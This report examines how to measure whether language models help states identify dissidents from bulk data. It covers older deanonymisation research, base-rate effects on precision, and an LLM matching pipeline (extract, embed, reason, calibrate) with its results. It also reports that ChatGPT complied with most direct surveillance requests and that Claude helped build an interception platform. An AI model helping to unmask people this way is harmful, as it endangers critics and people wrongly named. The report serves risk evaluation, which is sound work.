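# Measuring whether language models help identify dissidents from bulk data

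## What is being measured: dissidents, bulk data and uplift

Suppose an official in an interior ministry has a million social media posts. Most are about football, prices and family, but some criticize the government. The official wants the names of the people who wrote those.

Security services used informers, wiretaps and clerks to identify dissidents long before computers could analyse text. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a paper on AI and authoritarian government, argues that AI, though it did not originate state surveillance, sharply cuts the cost and labour of maintaining it at scale. Evaluators have only begun to test how far this holds for language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, when they are used to find a government's critics.

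A dissident is someone a state may punish for peaceful political, religious or journalistic activity. Bulk data means posts, chats, call logs, leaked customer files and other records about many people, most of whom are of no interest to the searcher.

### Three tasks

Identifying critics from bulk data starts with finding the critical posts. A person who spent ten seconds on each post would need about 2,800 hours to get through a million, or roughly a year and a half of working time. A model that sorts text at low cost could save most of that time, even if it never identified anybody. The work after sorting divides into three tasks.

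Deanonymisation is linking an unnamed record or pseudonymous account to a real person, or to another account of the same person. It uses details that people let slip, such as their city, their profession or the month of a sister's wedding. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between identifying the unknown owner of an account, finding a known person's hidden account, and determining whether two pseudonymous accounts belong to the same person.

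Network analysis means inferring groups and central people from who is connected to whom. An official may already have every name and want to know who organises the others. The output is a claim about a relationship, and correctness is harder to define because two people who message each other daily may be fellow activists or cousins.

Record linkage is deciding which entries in different databases refer to the same person. For example, one leaked file might have a person's phone number and address, and another their email and donations, with the name spelled differently in each.

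We can learn little about the other tasks from success at one of them, partly because the older tools worked better on some than on others. Lermen and colleagues point out that earlier deanonymisation attacks needed either structured data that an algorithm could match or a great deal of skilled manual effort. Working software already exists for tidy database fields, but there may be almost no alternative to a language model for years of rambling forum comments.

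### Scoring an identification

To score identifications, evaluators need ground truth, meaning the correct answers. Lermen and colleagues took theirs from 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave what was left to an agent, a language model that takes several steps on its own and uses tools such as web search. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and abstained on nearly all the rest.

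Precision is the share of identifications that are correct, here 226 out of 251, or 90%. Recall is the share of identifiable people who are correctly identified, here 226 out of 338, or 67%. The two usually trade off, because a system that names people only when its confidence is high makes fewer mistakes but misses more people.

Low recall gives dissidents some protection, but low precision puts other people in danger. Each of the 25 wrong answers pointed to a person who had not written the posts. A prosecutor who must convince a court needs high precision, but a security service willing to question ten people to find one can still use an error-prone tool to find dissidents. Precision also depends on the base rate, which is the share of searched records that belong to someone who can be matched. In the Hacker News test, that share was 100%.

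### Uplift is a difference

Uplift is how much better someone does a task with a model than with the best tools they would otherwise have. To calculate it, we subtract the result without the model, called the baseline, from the result with the model, keeping the kind of analyst, the task and the time allowed the same. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) takes the same approach to cyberattacks. It first estimates the risk assuming attackers make no significant use of AI, then estimates how much AI adds.

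A high score on a test of the model alone does not establish uplift, because the test doesn't measure how well analysts perform with the model or without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that a model's score on a fixed set of questions does not imply that people using the model will perform better at real tasks. The guidelines also object to the word "uplift" because it presupposes an improvement. An analyst using a model can do no better than before, or do worse if checking the names it wrongly suggests takes longer than identifying dissidents by hand.

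Usage of "uplift" also varies. OpenAI has used it for changes between versions of a model, according to the same guidelines. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) defines it as a boost in capability, or "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI", and assesses it by the speed, scale and depth of an operation. That definition combines an analyst's performance with a victim's injury, though either can change without the other.

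Measured uplift also depends on the baseline. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, describes a common arrangement in which one group gets AI tools and the other gets the internet without them, sometimes only as it stood in 2023. This is getting harder to arrange because search engines now have AI built in. It also measures only what AI as a whole has added. A company deciding whether to release a model, or how strictly it should refuse, needs to know what that model adds for an official who could use a rival one instead. In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, reports that some actors moved to open-source models when the company's safeguards created too much friction. Those actors lost only what Claude added over the replacement, which may be a lot or a little.

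### Capability, propensity and harm

A model has a capability if it can do the task when someone competent gets the best out of it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges that current tests cannot rule out a harmful capability, so a poor result is weaker evidence that a model can't do the task than it looks.

Propensity is what a model tends to do, which in this setting mostly means whether it will agree to help. *PropensityBench* (2025) tested what models would do if they had dangerous tools and found that general capability and safe behaviour under pressure were largely unrelated, so measuring one can't replace measuring the other. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) reports a finding about propensity, that ChatGPT complied with 33 of 55 direct surveillance requests. This doesn't show whether the answers would have helped an official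 more than a textbook would.

Harm means that somebody lost a job, their liberty or their life. It can happen without uplift, for example when an informer supplies the name, and uplift may lead to no harm if the developer closes the account before anyone acts on the results.

An invented example shows how far capability and uplift can diverge. Suppose 1,000 pseudonymous accounts wrote the critical posts, and a model can correctly name the owners of 600 from the text alone. Two agencies use the model. The first can order phone companies to hand over subscriber records, so a clerk looks up the number behind each account and correctly identifies 900 owners. The other 100 used borrowed SIM cards and were also careful in their writing, and the model identifies only 30 of them. The second agency can't get subscriber records because the platform is abroad and ignores its letters, so its analysts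 have to work from the posts.

| | Correct names without the model | Correct names with it | Analyst-hours without | Analyst-hours with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency with subscriber records | 900 | 930 | 100 | 110 |
| Agency without them | 50 | 600 | 500 | 500 |

The model is the same in both rows. It multiplies the second agency's correct names by twelve but adds only about 3% to the first agency's. The first agency's correct names per hour fall from 9 to about 8.5 because someone has to check the model's guesses. An average can obscure why the first agency might still be pleased. The 30 extra people are the ones who took the most trouble to hide, and the agency may want them more than the other 900.

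### What would count as meaningful

The measure in the example, correct names per analyst-hour, is the natural one where skilled staff are the bottleneck.

Cost per name matters more where money is the limiting factor. Lermen and colleagues spent $1 to $4 on each profile, or roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct name at their success rate, excluding the cost of checking the answers. By their estimate, the same work could take a human investigator hours. The model uses the same clues as a skilled investigator at a lower cost, and they do not claim that it sees anything the investigator would miss.

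A third possibility is that the task needs less skill with a model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses a similar test for biological and chemical weapons, based on whether a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. The test could be adapted fairly easily to identifying dissidents by measuring whether a clerk with no training in investigation can now do what used to take a specialist.

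The most demanding standard is that the task becomes possible for the first time. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* both require a risk to be "net new" before the company tracks it. An outcome qualifies if nobody could previously have brought it about at that scale, by that actor or for that cost, even if it was possible in some other way. Identifying every anonymous critic in a province on the budget of a provincial office might therefore be net new, although identifying one anonymous blogger is not.

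None of these frameworks sets a threshold for surveillance. OpenAI's governance framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI, and Meta's covers a similar list without manipulation. Their definitions of severe harm partly explain the omission. OpenAI's includes cases where a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, and Meta's focuses on catastrophes that are immediate or beyond remedy. Arrests made one at a time over several years fit neither description well. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) goes a little further by naming privacy and fundamental rights among the things developers should consider, but surveillance is not one of its four specified risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers' frameworks give unlawful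 surveillance less emphasis than other risks.

Evaluators therefore have to choose their own standard, and they should do so before they see results, because almost any model will look alarming on one of the four measures and harmless on another.

### Whose uplift

A lone harasser has one target, no legal powers and no records beyond what a search engine returns. This person can do little without a language model and has a small budget, but can afford a few dollars per attempt. The model's largest effect is to reduce the skill required.

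A contractor that sells to agencies profits from the difference between its fee and its wage bill, so a model is valuable to it mainly for the labour it saves. The model can save labour without identifying anyone. Anthropic describes a single consultant in Mali who used Claude to engineer an interception platform for the state, though the finished system ran on other models. A test that measured only whether Claude could name people from their posts would have missed this use.

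A poor state can often compel its own phone companies to hand over records, which puts it in the top row of the table for naming people. But it may lack the staff to read a million posts and the programmers to join the databases. A model could let such a state search records that had sat unused, which comes closest to making a task possible for the first time.

A rich state already has the records, analysts and software, so its gain should be mainly savings. Klein similarly told Axios that AI makes state surveillance cheaper and more efficient but does not fundamentally change whom governments target. The savings still matter, because an agency can spend them on watching more people. A rich state's advantages are also weaker outside its borders. In transnational repression, where a state tries to silence critics living in other countries, the target may use a foreign phone and a foreign platform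 that will not comply with the state's demands. For that target, even a wealthy security service can belong in the bottom row.

### Which evidence answers which question

Identification research from before language models provides a baseline of what software and patient investigators could already do. Matching experiments in closed datasets and tests of agents on the open web measure capability, while refusal tests measure propensity. Some matching experiments, such as those by Lermen and colleagues, compare the model with an older algorithm, so they don't measure how much it would help a ministry's analysts. Measuring uplift in the strict sense requires a controlled trial that randomly assigns analysts to work with or without the model.

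Company reports of misuse show that officials and contractors use these models, and what they use them for. The reports have no control group, and each company sees only the part of an operation that passes through its own product. Evidence of harm has to come from lawyers, relatives and human rights organisations, and an arrest record may not include which software identified the person.

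## Identification before language models, and how errors grow with population size

A ministry without a language model can still use deanonymisation methods from a quarter-century of published research. Some of these methods need only office software. How well they work depends mostly on whether the data are tables or free text.

### Birth dates and postal codes

Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist then at Carnegie Mellon University, paid twenty dollars for the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts. It gave the name, address, birth date, sex and ZIP code of 54,805 voters. Many states were sharing or selling hospital records that left out patients' names but kept details such as birth date, sex and ZIP code. Anyone with both files could use these details to match names to diagnoses.

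The link points to one person only if nobody else shares the same ZIP code, date of birth and gender. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) estimated from the 1990 census that this combination was probably unique for 87% of Americans, or 216 million out of 248 million. The share was 53% with the town in place of the ZIP code, and 18% with the county.

The census tables gave only headcounts by age group, so Sweeney used a counting rule. For people aged 19 to 24, six years of birth dates and two sexes make 4,380 combinations. If a ZIP code had no more than 4,380 residents of that age, Sweeney counted all of them as unique, and otherwise none. The rule is crude because it would count 4,000 residents as all unique, when only about 40% would be if they were spread randomly across the combinations. Golle, in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the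 US Population*, used the 2000 census and found that 63% of people were unique, which is probably the better figure to quote.

A searcher who wants a name also needs a second file that contains it. Schneier on Security's *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013) describes a later test on volunteers who had given DNA data to the Personal Genome Project. About 579 of the 1,130 profiles included all three facts. Sweeney's team used voter rolls and other public records to put names to 241 of the 579, or 42%. The project confirmed 97% of those names, counting nicknames as matches. Precision was therefore very high, but more than half of the 579 went unnamed.

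### Film ratings and phone masts

Exact matching fails when somebody mistypes a birth date. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) developed a method that tolerates such errors and tested it on the Netflix Prize dataset. Netflix had published about 100 million film ratings from 480,189 unnamed subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations.

The searcher starts out knowing a few films the target has seen, roughly when the target saw them, and whether the target liked them. The algorithm scores every record in the dataset against that knowledge. An obscure film counts for more than a blockbuster because fewer subscribers have rated it. The algorithm returns the best-scoring record as a match only if the gap between the best and second-best scores is more than 1.5 times the standard deviation of all the scores.

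Narayanan and Shmatikov ran simulations in which they took the searcher's knowledge from the target's own Netflix record. With eight ratings, two of which could be wrong, and dates up to 14 days off, their method could single out 99% of records. With two ratings and dates accurate to three days, it could single out 68%. They also tried the method on a few dozen real users of IMDb, a public film site, and found two whose best match in the Netflix data scored 28 and 15 standard deviations above the runner-up. They had no ground truth to confirm either match, and they warned that the trial did not show what share of IMDb users a searcher could find.

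Narayanan and Shmatikov also tested what happens when the target is missing. Netflix had released records for only about one subscriber in eight, so most people a searcher might look for were not in the data. They ran a search, deleted the target's record and ran the search again. The algorithm usually found the record the first time and returned no match the second time. The second run matters more for dissidents than the headline figures do, because it measures how often the method avoids naming a wrong person when the target is not in the data.

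Location records give similar results. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013) studied fifteen months of phone data on 1.5 million people, in which each entry gave the hour of a call and the antenna that carried it. Four such points from a person's trail were enough to single out 95% of people. Making the data coarser gave little protection, because uniqueness fell with roughly the tenth root of the resolution. Data ten times coarser would still single out about four-fifths as many people. *Unique in the shopping mall* (de Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues) found that four points identified 90% of 1.1 million people in credit card records. The share was lower in Shenzhen, where *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* found that four points singled out nearly 75% of people, and that knowing more points raised this to at most about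 80%.

Critics objected that these datasets were too small, since more people in a larger population should share the same four points. The privacy researcher El Emam estimated that only about 1% of people would still be unique among some 20 million. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye tested the objection in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (2021), using three months of call records from a million people. With three known points, the unique share fell only from 98% among 100,000 people to 93% among the full million. They also used El Emam's method to extrapolate from 200,000 people to a million, with two known points. The method predicted that 30% would be unique, but the true figure was about 70%.

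In the study's model, four points are enough to single out 93% of people in a population of 60 million. The proven lower bound is 22%, but it rises to 87% with a fifth point. Living in a large country therefore gives little protection against someone who knows a few of the places a person has been and when.

A security service may get those places and times from a critic's own posts. If it also has the phone company's records, which include subscribers' names, it can find the critic with a database query.

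### Writing style

Many critics leave no such trail and are known only by what they write. In the early 1960s, the statisticians Mosteller and Wallace used habits of wording to work out who had written the disputed Federalist papers, essays from the founding of the United States. Two people may use "since" and "because" in different proportions, for instance, and enough such small differences form a profile of each writer.

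Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues (2012), in *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification*, extended the idea to 100,000 candidate authors. According to Narayanan's blog post about the study, *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012), earlier methods based purely on style were limited to about 300 authors. The researchers turned each blog post into roughly 1,200 numbers, such as the frequency of capitalised words and of words used only once. They removed three posts from a blog, treated them as anonymous, and had the algorithm rank all 100,000 blogs by how well they matched those posts.

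The top guess was right 20% of the time, compared with one in 100,000 for a random guess. The right author was among the top 20 guesses in 35% of cases. The researchers also had the algorithm estimate its confidence and abstain when confidence was low. This raised precision from 20% to over 80% and halved recall to about 10%.

A dissident who keeps a cookery blog under their own name and a political one under a pseudonym is harder to identify. To test this, the researchers found about 2,000 pairs of blogs whose owners had listed both on their Google profiles. Given one blog of a pair, the algorithm picked out the other about 12% of the time. Letting it abstain raised precision to just over 50% but again halved recall. Overdorf and Greenstadt (2016), in *Blogs, Twitter Feeds, and Reddit Comments*, likewise found that the best methods did worse when the known and the anonymous writing came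 from different platforms. According to Narayanan, deliberately changing one's writing style appeared to be enough to defeat the algorithm.

### What the older methods needed

Wen and Li (2026) point out in *AGENTDOXX* that the older attacks required structured data, manual effort and engineering specific to each kind of data. Sweeney's link required two files with the same three columns. The Netflix method required a list of films with ratings and dates, and the phone studies required an antenna and an hour for every entry. Before these methods could identify someone from ten years of forum comments, a person had to read the comments and fill in the columns.

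The authorship study started from ordinary prose, but it took seven researchers more than two years. They deliberately discarded subject matter to measure style alone, so the algorithm could not use clues such as a home town that a blogger mentioned in every post. Narayanan expected a person to find such clues afterwards by reading through the shortlist.

For tidy records, the baseline has been strong and inexpensive for twenty years. For text, the baseline is a weak ranking of candidate authors by writing style, plus a skilled investigator with time to read. Lermen and colleagues compared their system with an adaptation of the Netflix method, which found almost nobody. The older method could run only after they had used a language model to extract the forum users' attributes. The near-zero score is fair evidence that the old software could not do this job, but it is not evidence that a trained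 analyst couldn't.

### Looking for a few people among a million

Most of these experiments searched for people who were in the data. A ministry with bulk data is in a different position, because most of the accounts it searches have no match in its files. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for what this does to precision:

precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the base rate and T is recall. M is the share of matchable people whom the system names wrongly, and F is the share of people with no match to whom it gives a name anyway. The numerator counts correct names, and the denominator counts all names the system gives, including those given to people with no match.

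In an invented example, 1,000 of one million accounts are matchable, so π is 0.1%. If T is 45% and M is 1%, the system names 450 of the 1,000 correctly and 10 wrongly. The number of further wrong names depends on how it treats the other 999,000 accounts.

| F | Names given to people with no match | Correct names | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,990 | 450 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 450 | 31% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 450 | 80% |
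| 0.001% | 10 | 450 | 96% |

In this example, a system that wrongly names one in 1,000 of the people who have no match produces more than two wrong names for every right one. To reach 90% precision, it could wrongly name only about one in 25,000 of them.

Searching more accounts for the same number of matchable people lowers precision, just as a higher error rate would. Suppose F stays at 0.001% and the ministry searches ten million accounts, but the number of matchable people is still 1,000. The wrong names among people with no match rise from 10 to 100, and precision drops from 96% to 80%. At 100 million accounts, precision is 31%. Recall stays at 45%, so an evaluator who tracks only recall would miss the decline. Precision would not change if the number of matchable people grew in proportion to the population.

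F may itself rise as the ministry's file of possible matches grows, because a larger file is more likely to include someone who resembles a stranger's account. The phone studies suggest that F rises slowly when the records are detailed, but it could rise much faster when a searcher has only a city and a profession.

### Do false alarms defeat the search?

An old argument against mass surveillance is that the people it looks for are rare, so even a very accurate system will produce mostly false alarms when it searches everybody. Investigators then spend their time on the wrong people, which makes the system useless to them. Lermen and colleagues accept the premise that when very few accounts have a match, any guess is probably wrong before one looks at the evidence.

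The argument is strong against a system that names everyone it can, but a searcher can set the system to abstain more often. In the authorship study, this raised the share of names that were correct from one in five to four in five, but halved the number of correct names. A state that wants to identify some of its critics, and doesn't mind which, may find that acceptable.

The larger weakness is the assumption that the process ends with the list. With F at 0.1%, the system in the example produces 1,459 names, of which 31% are correct. The search therefore raises the share of accounts worth investigating from one in a thousand to nearly one in three. If checking a name takes two hours, one officer could check the whole list in about 2,900 hours, or a year and a half, while checking all million accounts by hand would take two million hours.

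The checks also remove errors. Narayanan pointed out that police could require a blog host to hand over the login times of the top suspects and compare them with the times of the anonymous posts. If such a check confirmed 90% of the correct names and 5% of the wrong ones, it would cut the 1,459 names to about 455. Of these, 405 would be correct, a precision of 89%. This works only if the check uses new information, because an officer who looks again at the same city and profession will accept the same wrong matches.

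A repressive state may also be willing to accept false accusations. Officers who question the wrong person seldom face consequences, and the person questioned may become more careful about what they say in public, which the state may welcome. This tolerance probably has a limit, because if punishment falls on people almost at random, keeping quiet no longer protects anyone and the threat becomes less effective at silencing people. Officers' time is also limited. At an F of 1%, the list in the example has 10,450 names and would take one officer about eleven years to check.

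False alarms protect dissidents best where errors are common and names are hard to check. Checking is often hard in transnational repression, where the agency may have little besides the text and the model's guess. At home, where the agency can check a name in an afternoon, a list that is only 31% correct may be good enough.

Being on the list can harm people even if the check clears them. By then, an officer may have read their messages or visited their employer. A final precision of 89% does not include the thousand or so people whom the agency investigated and dropped.

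### Scoring errors per innocent person

Precision on its own is therefore a poor way to report a test. If an evaluator ran the system from the example only on people who have a match, 450 of its 460 identifications would be correct, a precision of 98%. The same system's precision on the million accounts is 31% if F is 0.1%. The first test doesn't measure F, because everyone in it has a match.

Evaluators should report errors per innocent person alongside precision. "Innocent" here means only that the person has no true match, since dissidents have done nothing wrong either. If T, M and F are stated separately, readers can work out the precision for a village or a country. Lermen and colleagues argue that these error rates should carry over to real use better than recall does, because there is no obvious reason why a cautious system would make more wrong guesses about ordinary profiles than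 about test profiles. That seems reasonable for strangers picked at random, but less so for a dissident's colleagues and fellow students, who share the dissident's city, employer and opinions. Tests should therefore include innocent people who resemble the targets.

The test should also include a large number of innocent people. If a system makes no errors on n innocent people, its true error rate for such people could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. To show that the false positive rate F is below 0.001%, an evaluator would need to test the system on about 300,000 innocent people and find no errors.

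Published tests are far smaller. Lermen and colleagues estimated F from 5,000 accounts with no match, so a single error would put F at 0.02%. They report that their system keeps 9% recall at 90% precision even if only one account in 10,000 has a match, and they conjecture from this that it would find a few people in very hard settings. Those figures require F to be no higher than about one in a million, so the estimate must rest on having seen no errors among the 5,000 accounts. That result is also compatible with an F as high as 0.06%, at which precision would be between 1% and 2%, so the test is too small to show whether the conjecture is right.

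An evaluator should report how many accounts the system wrongly matched, and also how many different people it wrongly named, out of how many it could have named. When the system wrongly matches an anonymous account, the authorities go after the person it named, who may never have used the platform. Someone with an unusual combination of job and home town could be the best available match for dozens of strangers' accounts.

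An evaluation also needs to count the wrong names in the baseline, since analysts working without a model accuse the wrong people too. A model that doubles the number of correct names per analyst-hour may also multiply the number of wrong ones by ten, and an evaluator would notice only by counting both.

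## Experiments that match accounts in closed datasets

In a closed dataset, the system must either pick someone from a fixed list of candidates or abstain. This lets evaluators change the length of the list and count every mistake. The setup also resembles the situation of a ministry that has already collected its files. Lermen and colleagues ran three experiments of this kind, separately from their test of a web-searching agent.

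### The four stages

In the system's extract stage, a language model condenses an account's posts into a short profile, with details such as city, profession and hobbies. In the search stage, another model turns each profile into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Software can compare embeddings quickly enough to pick a shortlist from tens of thousands of candidates.

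In the reason stage, a language model reads the shortlisted profiles and picks the one most likely to belong to the same person. In two of the experiments, a stronger model then checked that choice. The calibrate stage attaches a confidence score to each proposed match so the system can abstain when the score is low.

The Netflix method had much the same outline, but without an extract stage or a second look at the runners-up.

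### How the researchers knew the answers

The researchers could not verify matches for people who had stayed anonymous, so they created test cases from accounts whose owners were known. One experiment used 987 Hacker News users who, like those in the web-agent test, had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. The researchers again removed the links and other direct identifiers. For each LinkedIn profile, the system then searched about 89,000 active Hacker News users for the same person's account. An official who wants to find a suspect's anonymous posts has the same task.

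In the other two experiments, the researchers split each user's history on Reddit, a collection of discussion forums, into two parts and treated the parts as separate accounts. The film experiment used 9,781 people who had posted both in the main film forum and in at least one of five smaller ones. The system had to match each person's two sets of posts using film reviews alone.

The year-apart experiment left a one-year gap between the two parts of a user's history, so that users would not be discussing the same news in both. The system had to match 5,000 earlier histories against 10,000 later ones, half of which belonged to people who were not in the earlier set.

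### Results

The Hacker News experiment had the following recall at three levels of precision. "Effort" is how much the checking model reasons before it answers.

| Method | 90% precision | 98% precision | 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix method | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Search alone | 26.3% | 16.1% | 4.4% |
| Search and reason, low effort | 55.0% | 44.8% | 36.0% |
| Search and reason, high effort | 54.2% | 50.0% | 45.1% |

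At 99% precision and high effort, the system found the accounts of about 445 of the 987 people and made at most about four incorrect matches.

Lengthening the list of candidates reduced recall surprisingly little. At 90% precision, recall fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000. With search alone, it fell more steeply, from 47.6% to 26.6%. The figures at 99% precision are less stable. Recall on the full list is 45.1% in the main results but 33.0% in the analysis of list length, for what appears to be the same setting. The gap may arise because this precision allows only three or four mistakes, so adding or removing one confident error can change recall substantially.

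Film reviews were much less revealing. The system reached a recall of 8.5% at 90% precision and 2.8% at 99%, although it had fewer than 10,000 candidates to choose from. Nearly half of the users had mentioned only one film in both sets of posts, and recall rose sharply with the number of films in common:

| Films in common | Users | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
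| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| 2 to 4 | 3,693 | 8.4% | 2.5% |
| 5 to 9 | 1,118 | 23.2% | 7.1% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% | 17.0% |

Even these figures exclude the hardest cases, because the researchers dropped everyone whose two sets of posts had no film in common. How much a person has written therefore seems to matter at least as much as the number of possible matches. Someone who has posted twice about a protest is probably much harder to identify than someone who has run a political account for six years.

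All of these results assume that every target has a match on the list. The 9% recall at a base rate of one in 10,000 comes from the year-apart experiment and rests on too few unmatched accounts to be reliable. Lermen and colleagues had to leave out their best calibration method for that experiment, so the full system might do better.

### What each stage adds

Removing stages one at a time shows where the language model improves the results. In the Hacker News experiment, adding the reason stage doubled recall at 90% precision and increased it tenfold at 99%. The embedding search usually found people who resembled the target, but it was bad at distinguishing the right person from someone with a similar career.

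The year-apart experiment separates picking a candidate from deciding which picks to trust:

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix method | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Search | 38.3% | 16.0% |
| Search and selection | 47.8% | 20.3% |
| Search, selection and sorting | 67.3% | 38.4% |

In the selection step, a model chooses among the 15 closest candidates. The right one was among those 15 for about 80% of targets, so later steps can't correctly match more than that share. The sorting step then ranks the proposed matches as a chess tournament ranks players. A model judges which of two proposed matches is more plausible, the winner's rating goes up, and matches with similar ratings are compared in the next round. Fifteen rounds of about 2,500 comparisons each put thousands of matches in order, whereas comparing every possible pair of 5,000 matches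 would take about 12.5 million comparisons.

Sorting moves doubtful matches down the list without finding new ones, but it added about twice as much recall as selection did at 90% precision and four times as much at 99%. Embedding similarity was barely better than chance at separating users with a match from those without one. A ministry's files contain no match for most accounts, so the model's most valuable contribution there may be indicating when to abstain.

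Sorting needs a large batch of targets, so it suits an agency better than a stalker with one victim. It did not help in every experiment. In the film experiment, sorting with a weaker model after a strong model had already checked each match cut recall at 90% precision from 8.7% to 3.6%.

Nobody tested the effect of removing the extract stage. In the film and Hacker News experiments, the adapted Netflix method also used data extracted by a language model. In the year-apart experiment, it used only the list of forums where each person had posted. We therefore don't know how much of the total gain comes from extraction.

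### How far to trust the comparison

The gap between 0.1% and 45.1% comes from comparing one system with one old algorithm, an adaptation of the Netflix method. For Hacker News, the researchers reduced each person to 332 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether they knew a given programming language or had worked at a given company. The algorithm ranked the right account first for 5.1% of targets. The experiments did not test ordinary keyword search, a classifier trained on known pairs of accounts, or a comparison of writing style. Any of these might have beaten the algorithm without using a modern language model.

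Both methods in the film comparison start from the same titles, inferred ratings and dates, which makes the comparison seem fairer, but the checking model also reads the full text of the reviews. In Lermen and colleagues' illustration, it uses the fact that reviews from both accounts praise the same actor in the same rooftop scene, a detail the older method could not have used.

No trained analyst took part in these experiments either. An analyst with a LinkedIn page and a search box could probably find some of the 987 accounts by searching for posts that mention the same three employers. But they could hardly go through all 987 people in an afternoon, so the experiments are good evidence that the work has become automatic.

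The people in the tests were also not trying to hide their identities. Somebody who links a forum account to their professional page has no reason to keep their employer or home town out of their posts, and deleting the link later leaves any such details in place. Split histories have a similar problem, since both parts come from one account whose owner was not trying to seem like two people. Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall figures may be too high for these reasons.

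The figures for very large populations are extrapolations. On Hacker News, recall at 90% precision fell by about nine percentage points with each tenfold increase in candidates. Extending that trend gives 45% at a million candidates and 27% at 100 million. For the year-apart experiment, a line through the results at three list lengths gives about 35% at a million. The researchers call this a coarse extrapolation with large margins of error. The estimates are uncertain partly because the reason stage can choose only from the shortlist, and nobody has measured how often the right person would still make the shortlist among a million candidates.

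The results may also be too low. The models date from late 2025, and more capable ones have come out since. More reasoning effort doubled recall at 99% precision in the film experiment, so better reasoning would probably improve the results further. The researchers also treat that gain as evidence that the models were not simply relying on Reddit and Hacker News posts memorized in training. This evidence is only partial, because longer reasoning may also help a model retrieve memorized posts.

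### Inferring attributes from text

Research on the extract stage predates the matching experiments. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero et al., 2023) asked language models to infer eight attributes, including location, age, occupation and income, from the comments of 520 Reddit users. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting to make a "hook turn", a traffic manoeuvre associated with Melbourne. The first guess from GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was right in 85.5% of cases. After commercial software removed every place name it could detect, GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 86% to about 55%.

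Human readers supplied the correct answers in that study, and they could use search engines and see which forum each comment came from. The test therefore covered only what a person had managed to work out, and the model could not score higher than the readers. But the readers needed about 112 hours, or 13 minutes per profile, and Staab and colleagues estimated that the model was 240 times faster and 100 times cheaper.

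Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, built AutoProfiler, a system that divides the job among four agents. With GPT-4, it profiled a Twitter user in about 30 seconds at a cost of $0.59, compared with roughly an hour for a person. It also beat the single-pass method of Staab and colleagues on a benchmark of invented users. Khan, He and colleagues (2026), in *GraphProfiler*, reran that comparison using the same model for all methods and found no advantage: AutoProfiler scored 88.3% and the single-pass method 88.7%. AutoProfiler finished only 144 of 208 real Reddit users' histories, failing mostly on people who had written a great deal. The single-pass method appears to be the better measure of what models can do at this task.

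Khan and colleagues also traced each inference back to particular posts. In the real Reddit histories, these posts were typically about 3% of everything a user had written, and removing them lowered the model's accuracy much more than removing the same number at random. A person who knew which posts revealed the most could protect themselves by editing those few.

The attribute closest to dissent is political opinion. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, tested whether models could tell Republicans from Democrats by what they wrote about other subjects. On Reddit, GPT-4o reached an F1 score of 0.80, where F1 combines precision and recall and guessing would score 0.50. Posts about religion, economics and health revealed more about a user's party than posts about sport or fashion. On single texts, the model only modestly outperformed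 older software, scoring 0.62 on Reddit against 0.58 for the best conventional classifier. Its lead grew when it combined its judgements across everything a user had written.

These results don't carry over easily to a search for dissidents. The Reddit users were active partisans whose comments other partisans had upvoted, and half of the sample belonged to each party. If only 1% of a population are dissidents, and a model correctly classifies 80% of dissidents and 80% of everyone else, only about 4% of the people it flags will be dissidents. There is also no equivalent published experiment for a country where critics disguise their views because stating them is dangerous.

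### From attributes to a name

Even an accurate profile can fit many people. Suppose a model infers that an account belongs to a male nurse in his early thirties in a particular city. In an invented country of ten million adults, 500,000 might live in that city, of whom 5,000 are nurses, 500 are male nurses and 50 are the right age. To find the account's owner, the official still needs a register of nurses and a way to choose among the 50 men. If each of the four inferences has an 85% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, all four will be right only 52% of the time. In the other 48% of cases, the owner is probably not among the 50.

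Some attributes also narrow the search much more than others. Knowing someone's sex halves the number of candidates, while a date of birth leaves only a tiny fraction. Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) account for this in *RAT-Bench*. They had a model infer details from invented texts that anonymisation software had cleaned, then used census data to estimate how many Americans would share those details. They counted a person as re-identified if the model recovered a direct identifier, such as an address, or if fewer than five people would fit the details. This is a better measure of danger than the share of attributes guessed correctly, but it doesn't require the model to name anyone.

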